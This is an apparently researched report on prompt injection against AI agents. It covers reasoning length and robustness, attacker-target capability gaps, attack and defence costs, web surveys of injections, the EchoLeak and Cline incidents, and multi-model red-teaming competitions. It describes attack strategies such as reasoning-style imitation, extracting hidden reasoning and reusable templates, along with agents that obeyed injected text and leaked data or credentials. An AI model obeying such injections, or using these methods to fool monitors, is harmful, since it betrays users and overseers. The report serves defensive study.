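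*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that altered images fooled a version of o1 that processes pictures 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the longest reasoning OpenAI tested.

A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed at the lowest reasoning setting, apparently because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. The success rate rose as the model became able to follow it, then fell towards zero with further reasoning.

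Attackers can also target the amount of reasoning. One attack that got the model to think less worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. Developers can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning is also a warning sign. Asking for more reasoning reduced attack success on average. But at every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, and some of that reasoning was an unproductive loop.

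Forty human testers also tried to jailbreak o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. A successful attack took 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the next three and 22.6 at the highest. OpenAI numbered the levels but didn't report the compute for each, so these figures don't show how much extra reasoning it took to double the number of attempts.

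### Reasoning that attackers can read or influence

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. QwQ-32B ignored an unrelated instruction in its data about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning, and about 75% of the time with 16,000. The researchers think longer reasoning helped mainly because their prompt explicitly told the model not to follow instructions in the data, and the model had more chance to refer back to that order and apply it.

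Their main objection is that OpenAI's test assumed attackers can't see the reasoning. They therefore scored the reasoning text and counted any malicious content there as a failure, whatever the final answer was. By this measure, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% with 100 tokens to below 20% with 16,000.

Wu and colleagues explain the fall with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a small chance p of being malicious, then the chance of at least one malicious token among L tokens is:

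chance ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p were one in 10,000, an invented figure, the chance would be 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This is a serious problem when the attacker wants a secret, because the secret needs to appear in the visible reasoning only once. It matters less for prompt injection, as Wu and colleagues say, because the attacker usually needs the agent to act. The argument also assumes that the risk never disappears, but a model that has recognised an injection may be nearly safe for the rest of its reasoning.

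The danger is greater if an agent can call tools while it reasons, because one bad step can do harm before the model reaches a conclusion. In a simulation of such an agent, a Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe calls in every case with 100 tokens, but in only about 87% with 8,000. The model had no real tools and only wrote out the calls, so this is early evidence.

An attacker who can see the defender's reasoning can also learn from it why an attempt failed. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with attackers built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and given 150 queries per scenario. Hiding the defender's reasoning raised the share of scenarios in which it resisted from 61% to 73% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 92% to 100% for Gemini 4 Argon. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, it changed the share by only two percentage points.

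Hiding the reasoning takes no extra compute, so it is worth doing even for a modest gain. But open-weight developers can't do it, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. Hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public contest that Wu and colleagues cite, participants extracted it at least ten times from each of o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

An attacker can also imitate the target model's reasoning without seeing it during the attack. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that injections written in the style of that reasoning succeeded up to 50% of the time, while injections with the same goal written in a user's voice never succeeded.

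### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is the clearest test of what reasoning contributes. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports this comparison for three models, all without extra safeguards. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in browsing.

| Task and model | Successful attempts, thinking on | Successful attempts, thinking off | Scenarios broken, on | Scenarios broken, off |
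|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% | 23 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% | 7 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% | 13 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% | 7 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Computer use, Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% | 4 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% | 81 of 129 | 60 of 129 |
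| Browsing, Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% | 9 of 129 | 7 of 129 |
| Browsing, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% | 11 of 129 | 15 of 129 |

With thinking on, attacks against Opus 4.8 succeeded less than half as often in coding but nearly twice as often in browsing. Both differences look too large to be chance, and Anthropic doesn't explain them. The attacks themselves may be responsible, since an injection developed against a model with thinking on could work less well with it off, and vice versa.

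For the two newer models, most of the differences between thinking on and thinking off are too small to interpret. Moving from one model to the next had a much larger effect. With thinking on, the attack success rate in browsing was more than eight times as high against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5. Coding results may have improved partly because the attacker had practised on earlier models but not on the newest ones. When Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards for browsing, attacks succeeded in at most one of the 129 scenarios against any of these models, with or without thinking.

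### Why thinking helps some models and hurts others

The effect also varies between developers. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a static attack on tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. It replayed each task up to the point where the agent reads an injection, then ran the rest several times with thinking on and off. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent at least partly obeyed the injection.

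| Model | Workplaces | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All four | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | Banking | 94% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | Banking | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Banking and team chat | 62% | 80% |

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found a similar rise for Qwen-Flash. Turning thinking on raised one attack's success rate from 33% to 66% in banking and from 47% to 71% in team chat. The paper's explanation is that thinking made the model better at carrying out the injected task but no better at spotting the attack. This would fit OpenAI's multiplication result, and might explain the huge rise for Nemotron, a small model that may have struggled to complete the attacker's task without thinking. Researchers could check by giving each model the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. If a model can't do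 the task even then, its low attack success rate isn't evidence that it resists attacks.

The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the differences, because Qwen3-8B wrote about 1,100 to 1,200 tokens after reading each of three kinds of injection in banking. Thinking cut the attack success rate from 60% to 38% when the injection posed as a message from the user, but only from 36% to 29% when it openly told the agent to drop its instructions. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model has more to deliberate about when two requests both seem to come from the user, but they haven't tested this directly.

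Their replays also show when the agent decides. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B nearly always did the same thing in the same situation, and differences between situations accounted for 91% of the variation in outcomes. With thinking, that figure fell to 62%, so more depended on what the model happened to write. In banking, 66% of the variation was already determined when the model read the injection, rising to 78% after it had written 30% of its reasoning and 87% after 70%.

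A second model could therefore watch the reasoning and intervene before the agent acts. Cheap monitors were bad at predicting which runs would go wrong, and 30% of the way through the banking tasks they did no better than chance at distinguishing between runs of the same situation. Stronger models did much better. The most accurate method ran the agent forward four times from its current point and had GPT-5 judge the resulting tool calls. Each check needs four continuations and four judgements, which multiplies the defender's costs. It also needs a safe copy of the environment if the agent takes several steps.

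McDonald and colleagues offer another explanation for the mixed results, that reasoning strengthens the resistance a model already has from training. Giving a vision-language model more time to reason about altered images helped little at first, but it helped substantially after they had adversarially trained the part that processes images. If agents behave the same way, developers would need to fund adversarial training before extra reasoning was worth its cost.

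The Claude results don't clearly support this. Thinking made little difference to Opus 5, but its attack success rates were already near zero, which left little room for improvement. The two problems also differ, because an altered image can stop a model from recognising what the image shows, whereas an agent can read a fraudulent email correctly and still treat it as genuine.

### The gap between attacker and target

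General capability could help the defender even without longer reasoning. But the attacker can use a capable model too, so the gap between the two models may matter more than how capable either one is. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested this for jailbreaks, with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The researchers removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts to make its target comply with each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the best result from four attack methods.

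They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. To calculate the gap, they converted each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and subtracted the target's figure from the attacker's. Their median line across targets, excluding four early Llama models, is:

log-odds of a successful jailbreak = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

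When the attacker and target have equal scores, the gap is zero and the success rate is about 31%. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the rate is about 8%. If those scores are swapped, it is about 71%. On this line, equal progress on both sides doesn't change the success rate, and the side with the better model has the advantage.

The four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their scores predicted, possibly because of heavy safety training or a habit of refusing too much. A developer can therefore protect a weak model, though this may make it less useful. The best predictor of an attacker's success was its score on social-science questions, not on science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this reflects skill at persuasion, which would fit OpenAI's observation that real injections increasingly resemble social engineering.

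They also predict that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake human ability. This assumes that a human attacker's ability is fixed, at an exam score of 89.8%. But people can learn from one attack to the next and use AI tools, and human attackers did better than an automated search in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

The same line may not apply to prompt injection. A more capable model may be better at recognising the harm in a jailbreak, but an injection can ask for something that looks innocent. Training can also make up for an attacker's lack of general ability. RL-Hammer, a small trained attacker, usually succeeded against GPT-5, a far more capable model. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that specially trained attackers may not fit their curve.

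Tests on agents have had mixed results. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the most capable Gemini model was both the strongest attacker and the hardest target. Anthropic reports that more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family were also harder to attack, based on recorded human attacks and with all the models using reasoning. Within 15 attempts, an attacker would succeed 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

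But in Anthropic's browser test, with thinking turned on for both models, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, and in only nine against the smaller Sonnet 5. A company that chose the more capable model for security would have made browsing much less safe, at least without the extra safeguards.

### Who pays for the extra reasoning

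Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning makes every task more expensive. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agent writes 1,000 more tokens per task at $10 per million tokens, which adds one cent to each task. If one task in 100,000 contains an injection, the developer pays $1,000 in extra reasoning for each attack the agent encounters.

An attacker who tests injections on their own account also pays for the agent's extra reasoning in every trial. Doubling the price of a call therefore roughly doubles the cost of finding an injection that works, even if the reasoning doesn't make the agent any harder to fool. But the attacker stops paying once the search ends, while the defender pays for as long as the agent runs. At an assumed five cents a call, 200 trials cost $10, and the attacker can reuse the finished text.

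QwQ-32B went from obeying 65% of injected instructions to obeying 25% as its reasoning grew 160-fold. If the odds of obeying fell by the same factor with each doubling of reasoning, halving them took roughly eight times as much reasoning. On the crude estimate from Google DeepMind's data, an attacker could offset a halving of the odds with about 50% more queries. These figures come from different models and attacks, so they can't be combined into a ratio of defence costs to attack costs. But for developers to win by reasoning alone, each halving would have to take much less extra reasoning than it did here.

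Two things could reduce what the defender pays for longer reasoning. Users often want it anyway because it improves the agent's work, in which case any added security is free. Developers can also reserve it for risky moments, such as when an agent has read a stranger's text and is about to send a message or make a payment. Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more compute when the stakes are high. But attackers can raise the defender's costs with text that traps the model in a long loop, even if the agent never follows the attacker's instructions.

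### Measurements that would settle the matter

Researchers could settle this by giving one agent several reasoning budgets, say 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and training a new attacker against each. If they trained an attacker against only one budget, the test might measure how well its injections transfer to the others rather than how well the agent resists. They would record what the attacker spends to succeed in half the scenarios and what the agent's reasoning costs on ordinary tasks with no attack. Plotting these together would show how the attacker's cost changes as the defender spends more on reasoning.

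The experiment would need to cover coding, browsing and computer use separately, because the effect of thinking on Opus 4.8 changed direction between them. It would also need repeated runs, because Jia and colleagues found that two runs of the same task could disagree up to 35% of the time when the agent was thinking. In the travel setting, thinking lowered the success rate by 4.6 percentage points, but comparing single runs would have shown an increase 14% of the time.

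Researchers could separate the effects of reasoning and capability by repeating the experiment on several sizes of one open-weight model, all with the same safety training. They would test each size against the same attackers, with thinking on and off. If the larger models resisted better even with thinking off, capability would help independently of reasoning. If they resisted better only with thinking on, a developer who bought a larger model for security would also have to pay for its reasoning on every task.

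## What attacks and defences cost outside the laboratory

Laboratory attackers can usually try hundreds of times, see the result of each attempt and lose nothing by failing. A criminal who emails a stranger's AI assistant may get only a few tries, receive no feedback and not know which model reads the mail. Practising on a purchased account helps, but the victim's employer may have added filters and tools that the criminal can't copy. Unlike a laboratory attacker, the criminal also has to make money from a successful attack.

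However, some criminals steal computing that researchers would have to pay for. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a campaign that took logins for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI providers from more than 30,000 files that developers had accidentally left exposed online. Other criminals buy such logins, so a search that would cost a researcher $1,000 may cost them much less.

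### How much work a success took

A contest run by Microsoft gives the best public record of the human effort needed to get past several defences. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. They made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 different texts. The assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini or the open-weight model Phi-3.

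To succeed, an email had to reach the model, escape detection and make the assistant send a message with exactly the right recipient and content. Contestants knew which defence they faced and learned which of these steps each attempt had passed, but they couldn't see what the assistant wrote.

In the first phase, about 3,000 of 371,000 submissions (under 1%) succeeded. Around 180,000 got past the detectors, but only 7,200 of those made the assistant call its email tool. Among the emails the detectors caught, 19% triggered the tool, compared with 4% of those they missed. Rewording an injection to avoid detection seems to weaken it, although some of the gap may come from harmless emails that contestants sent to probe the detectors.

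The table compares three detectors. TaskTracker checks a model's internal activations for signs that it has drifted from the user's task, and the LLM judge is a language model that checks each email for an injection. The share of teams that beat each defence was measured with GPT-4o-mini on the last of the contest's four levels, where the assistant also had to send a figure taken from another email. The last two columns come from tests after the contest, and the detectors' settings may have differed between them.

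| Defence | Average attempts before a team's first success | Teams that eventually beat it | Attacks caught | False alarms on real emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 60% | 60.4% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 159 | 44% | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 506 | 32% | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All combined | not reported | 17% | 99.8% | 10.0% |

If an attempt takes a minute and the attacker's time is worth $50 an hour (both invented figures), a first success cost about $75 against the classifier and $420 against the judge. The attempt counts understate the difficulty because they leave out teams that never succeeded. For the judge, the standard deviation was 948 attempts, nearly twice the average of 506, so a typical team probably needed far fewer attempts than the average while a few needed thousands.

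Before the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks. In that phase, nobody beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini, though at least three teams did on Phi-3. The phase lasted only five weeks, and the organisers changed too many things at once to tell which helped. Still, layered defences did better here than most of the tests by Nasr and colleagues would suggest.

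### Injections on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample.

Most of the people responsible were site owners, not criminals. They had placed 81% of these injections on their own sites, while comments and other user posts accounted for only 2%. Searches of internet-connected servers found another 3,300 injections, bringing the total to about 15,400. Around 4,000 of them were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to promote somebody's reputation. Khodayari and colleagues then tested how often 13 models followed such text when summarising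 a page. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, hidden advertising and attempts to drive crawlers away. They also found a few attempts at theft or destruction, mostly crude, and little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the number of cases, so this could mean a rise from 25 to 33, for example.

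Both searches began with phrases typical of known injections, so they would find crude attacks more easily than subtle ones. An injection disguised as routine office business, which OpenAI considers the most effective kind, might contain none of those phrases. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and most social media. The searches therefore show that crude injections are rare on the open web and mostly harmless, but they provide much less evidence about skilled attackers.

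Some attackers want money. The security company Zscaler found one campaign that tried to get agents to make payments and another that impersonated a cryptocurrency service. According to SC Media, a trade publication, Zscaler linked the payment scam to ten code repositories behind similar sites, which asked for small sums to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The attacker evidently thought the scam worth repeating, but that doesn't show that any agent outside a test paid.

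### Detections and criminal tools

Security companies also see traffic that never appears on the public web. Check Point Research reports that detections of long malicious texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. It interprets the rise as a sign of more indirect injection, because hostile web pages and documents tend to be long.

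That is possible, but Check Point Research also says that prompts have come to include more outside material as companies adopt agents, which gives a detector more text to flag even if attackers do nothing new. Detections also include false alarms and failed attacks. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of long prompts would produce a figure of this size even if there were no attacks.

Criminals have started to sell tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 study of criminal forums, found programs that generate hostile emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint considers them experimental and doubts that one of the PDF methods works. They may disappoint buyers, as earlier AI tools made for crime did. Check Point Research says the market for those earlier tools shrank after users found them technically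 weak, and that most serious criminals went back to ordinary commercial models.

The $150 is a seller's asking price for a tool that may never produce a working attack. The price of a proven injection against a leading agent would be more useful, but there seems to be no public market for such injections. Google pays outside researchers for reports of AI vulnerabilities, but its post does not list the amounts. The closest thing to a price may be the $500 per challenge in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, but that paid for attacks on research setups.

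### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. Copilot is an assistant that can read a worker's mail and files. When the worker later asked it a question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents and follow instructions hidden in the email. The data could then leave the company without the worker clicking on anything.

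*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot that had to get past a classifier for injections, a filter on links in Copilot's answers and a browser rule limiting contact with outside addresses. The attacker therefore had to know ordinary web security as well as how to fool the model, and counting the prompts an attacker tries would not capture that knowledge.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them. But the fix came about four months after the flaw was discovered, and a criminal who had found it first could have used it for at least that long. At most, the victim would have noticed a broken image.

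### The Cline hijack

In December 2025, Cline, which makes an AI coding agent, set up an automated process in which Claude read every new issue, or bug report, that the public filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that Claude could also run commands, so anyone with a GitHub account could try to hijack it through an issue's title. The process couldn't publish software itself, but it shared temporary storage with one that could, which gave an attacker a route to the company's publishing credentials.

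Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't respond until Khan made it public on February 9, then removed the process within 30 minutes. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) dates the theft of the credentials to January 27, 13 days earlier. Cline tried to cancel the credentials but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the one that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which stayed available for about eight hours.

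The altered version installed an extra, harmless program. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says the evidence is consistent with a research demonstration. The same access could have delivered malware to everyone who installed the update, so the harm was small mostly because the attacker held back.

The Hacker News (2026) attributes the flaw to excessive permissions as well as the injection. A more resistant model might have stopped the attack, but so would narrower permissions or a quick response to Khan's report, neither of which would have taken much computing.

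### Why attacks and repairs both spread

More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. They used the same assistant behind much the same filters, so an attack email that worked at one company would probably have worked at many others. Because they shared the same system, Microsoft could also protect them all with one fix.

Cline's fix spread more slowly because its users run the tool on their own computers and had to install the corrected version and remove the extra program themselves. Open-weight models have a similar problem, since a developer can release a safer version but can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

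An attack can still work on other products after one product has been fixed. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails against models that the contestants had never attacked and counted how often the assistant made the forbidden tool call. GPT-4o did so in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47%, Meta-SecAlign 70B in 32% and GPT-5 with high reasoning in 22.8%. GPT-5's rate on standard agent tests had been at most 0.2%. When the researchers turned the GPT-4o assistant into a coding agent, the emails still worked in 37% of cases. Newer models would probably resist more of the emails, but an attacker can choose victims who still use older models.

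Copying is common on the web too, where 54 templates account for 95% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Defenders can also reuse what they learn. Microsoft's organisers used attacks from the first phase to build a blocklist for the second.

### Finding an attack and profiting from it

An attacker who can write a working injection still has to get it to agents that have something worth taking. A simple formula separates these costs:

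profit = N × (p × g − d) − F

F is the cost of finding the text, N is the number of agents that read it before someone blocks it, p is the chance that an agent obeys it, g is the attacker's gain from each success, and d is the cost of reaching each agent. Laboratory tests mostly measure F and p.

Suppose an attacker pays $150 for a month's use of a criminal tool, reaches agents for free and gets $5 from each one that obeys. If 1% obey, the attacker needs 3,000 agents to read the text to break even. If 8% obey, 375 are enough. Khodayari and colleagues measured rates in this range for summaries, but agents may obey less often when asked to spend money. Getting thousands of agents with payment access to visit an obscure website could easily be harder than writing the injection.

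This would explain why there are so few serious attempts on the web even though researchers keep breaking agents. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works well. Google expects this to change, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and automation is making attacks cheaper. In either case, the fact that there are few attacks now isn't good evidence that the defences are strong.

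Prompt injection seems to make more financial sense for businesses that want promotion. They can add a sentence to their own website for almost nothing, and a favourable recommendation may bring in a customer. Check Point Research reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of links that offered to summarise a page with AI but contained hidden instructions telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

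Spies are at the other extreme. They may want one particular inbox, so N is close to 1, but the gain could justify months of work. Very little evidence exists about such attacks, partly because the victims may never notice them. Nobody has published reliable figures for what attackers of any kind have earned from prompt injection, so knowing the cost of finding an attack isn't enough to tell whether it is profitable.

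### What defenders pay to keep watch

False alarms are one of the few burdens of running a defence that researchers have measured. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their detectors on 1,000 real emails from a public research collection of mail from Enron, an energy company. Together, the detectors wrongly flagged 10% of them. The researchers consider this rate too high for a working product without further adjustment.

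The false-alarm rate matters so much because attacks are rare. If one email in 100,000 contained an injection, the combined detectors would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real attack. At a minute each, checking them would take 167 hours. The text classifier raised no false alarms on the sample, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 false alarms for each attack. It also missed 40% of the first phase's attacks, and the original version missed 58% of the second's. A company can block suspicious emails automatically instead of paying someone to check them, but its agents will then miss some genuine mail.

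Companies also have to prepare for attacks that get through. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026), Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, recommends live monitoring, automatic ways to stop an agent, short-lived credentials, and safety and security teams that respond to incidents together, because an attack can unfold in minutes or hours. The article gives no costs for these measures. Fogel also warns that lists of approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier, because the agent already had permission for everything the attacker needed.

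Cline's account of its response shows the work an incident can create. The company checked every release on four distribution channels over eight weeks, replaced its publishing credentials and changed how it issues new ones. It also began working with outside security firms and drawing up a formal process for handling reports like Khan's. Cline hasn't published how many hours or how much money this took, but the total was almost certainly far more than the attacker spent on writing an issue title.

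Some defenders give up features to make their systems safer. Cline removed its AI-powered handling of bug reports and says any replacement will be unable to run commands. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. A company that uses these options is safer from hostile email, but its assistant also can't use helpful information in the blocked messages from customers and suppliers.

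## How security is distributed among developers

Most companies that run AI agents can't retrain the underlying model, so they start with whatever resistance its developer has built in and add the protection they can afford. That built-in resistance varies a lot. In the largest public comparison, a successful attack took about 12 attempts on one leading model and about 200 on another.

### A competition across 13 models

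Gray Swan ran that comparison as a three-week competition, with help from several AI developers and from government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 of them succeeded. The prize fund was $40,000, or less than $5 per successful attempt.

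The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, finance or home automation, in 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer through its screen. The published success rates leave out four pilot scenarios and cover the other 37. Three of the models can't process images, so they were tested on only 29 of those.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave a final reply that hid it. According to Dziemian (2026), one of the organisers, the question was whether attackers can hijack an agent without the user noticing. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

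Participants had more information than most real attackers. They could see the conversation up to the point of the injection, and they knew which action the agent had to take. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the website hid the models' names and shuffled their order. The organisers asked developers to switch off any filters around their models, and most models ran without extended thinking.

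| Model | Developer | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% | 77 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | Moonshot | 4.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% | 12 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were also among the more resistant models. If an attempt takes a minute and the attacker's time is worth $50 an hour, as in the earlier estimate for Microsoft's email contest, each success cost about $170 in labour against Opus 4.5 and $10 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes against every model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so more time would probably have produced more. But the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them.

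The concealment rule makes every model look safer than it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those passed the check on the reply. For Opus 4.5 that share was only 24%, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini was therefore hijacked about eight times as often as Opus, or 17 times as often if only concealed hijacks are counted. These figures are rough because nine of the scenarios used just one of the two checks.

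Attack success also varied with the kind of work, from 4.82% of attempts on agents with tools to 3.13% on agents operating a screen and 2.51% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when operating a screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real transcripts and suspect that these resembled the models' safety training.

Models' general ability explained little of the difference in how well they resisted attacks. The organisers compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and found a correlation of −0.31 that could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Among the three Claude models, the more capable ones resisted attacks better, but three is too few to establish a rule.

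### Which attacks worked on other models

The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They added two models that had not been in the competition, Gemini 3 Pro and a non-thinking version of Kimi K2. The table shows some of the results.

| Target | Weights | Replayed attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
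| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, no thinking | Open | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every replayed attack had already worked on at least one model. The collection also contains more attacks that succeeded against the weaker models, with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with 44 against Opus 4.5.

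Attacks that beat a resistant model often beat weaker ones. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. But none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. The table's 2.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 includes the 44 attacks that had already beaten it. At least half of those worked again, accounting for 22 or more of the roughly 67 successes, so at most about 1.7% of the other models' attacks succeeded.

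An attacker who wants to reach customers of many developers therefore benefits most from practising on the hardest model, which takes more attempts but produces more widely useful attacks. A single skilled person can create a problem for most of the industry. One participant achieved all 63 recorded successes of a template based on a fictional framing, which worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

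### The comparison in July 2026

Gray Swan and its partners later collected new attacks in 28 harder scenarios, again covering tools, coding and computer use. Anthropic used 1,130 of these attacks to compare recent models in its July system card for Claude Opus 5. An attempt here means trying one recorded attack, without revising it afterwards. All the models used extended thinking. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may have included some. The figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's account of the same test.

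| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than a series of 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic also reports results for Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns that they aren't directly comparable, because participants had attacked that model while creating the collection.

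Anthropic is an interested party. It proposed the original competition and uses Gray Swan's automated attacker in its own testing, so its models may be unusually well prepared for this style of attack. But OpenAI and Meta also took part in the original competition, and any safeguards on the public services would have helped Anthropic's competitors.

Anthropic also came first on a different test, by a smaller margin. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026), a page on a benchmark-results site, lists attack success rates from May for five models without added defences. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, 10.7%, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 16.6%, GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2%, GLM-5 at 27.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6%.

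The lead disappeared in one part of that benchmark. When the injection arrived through a group chat, the attack succeeded in every case against all five models, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026). With 15 cases per model, the true rate could be as low as about 80%, which would still be very poor. A company whose agent reads group chats would have gained no protection from these attacks by choosing the model with the best overall score.

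### Why most published scores can't be ranked

The July comparison predates GPT-6, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. Developers publish results for their newer models, but mostly from their own tests, and the conditions vary so much that the percentages measure different things.

| Test | Attacker | Attempts behind the score | Agent's work | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
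| Gray Swan's competition | People revising their attacks | Average over all attempts | Tools, coding, computer use | Off |
| Gray Swan's recorded attacks | A fixed set of proven attacks | 1, 10 or 15 | Tools, coding, computer use | Off for Claude, unknown for others |
| Anthropic's browser test | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 10 per scenario | Browsing | Reported both off and on |
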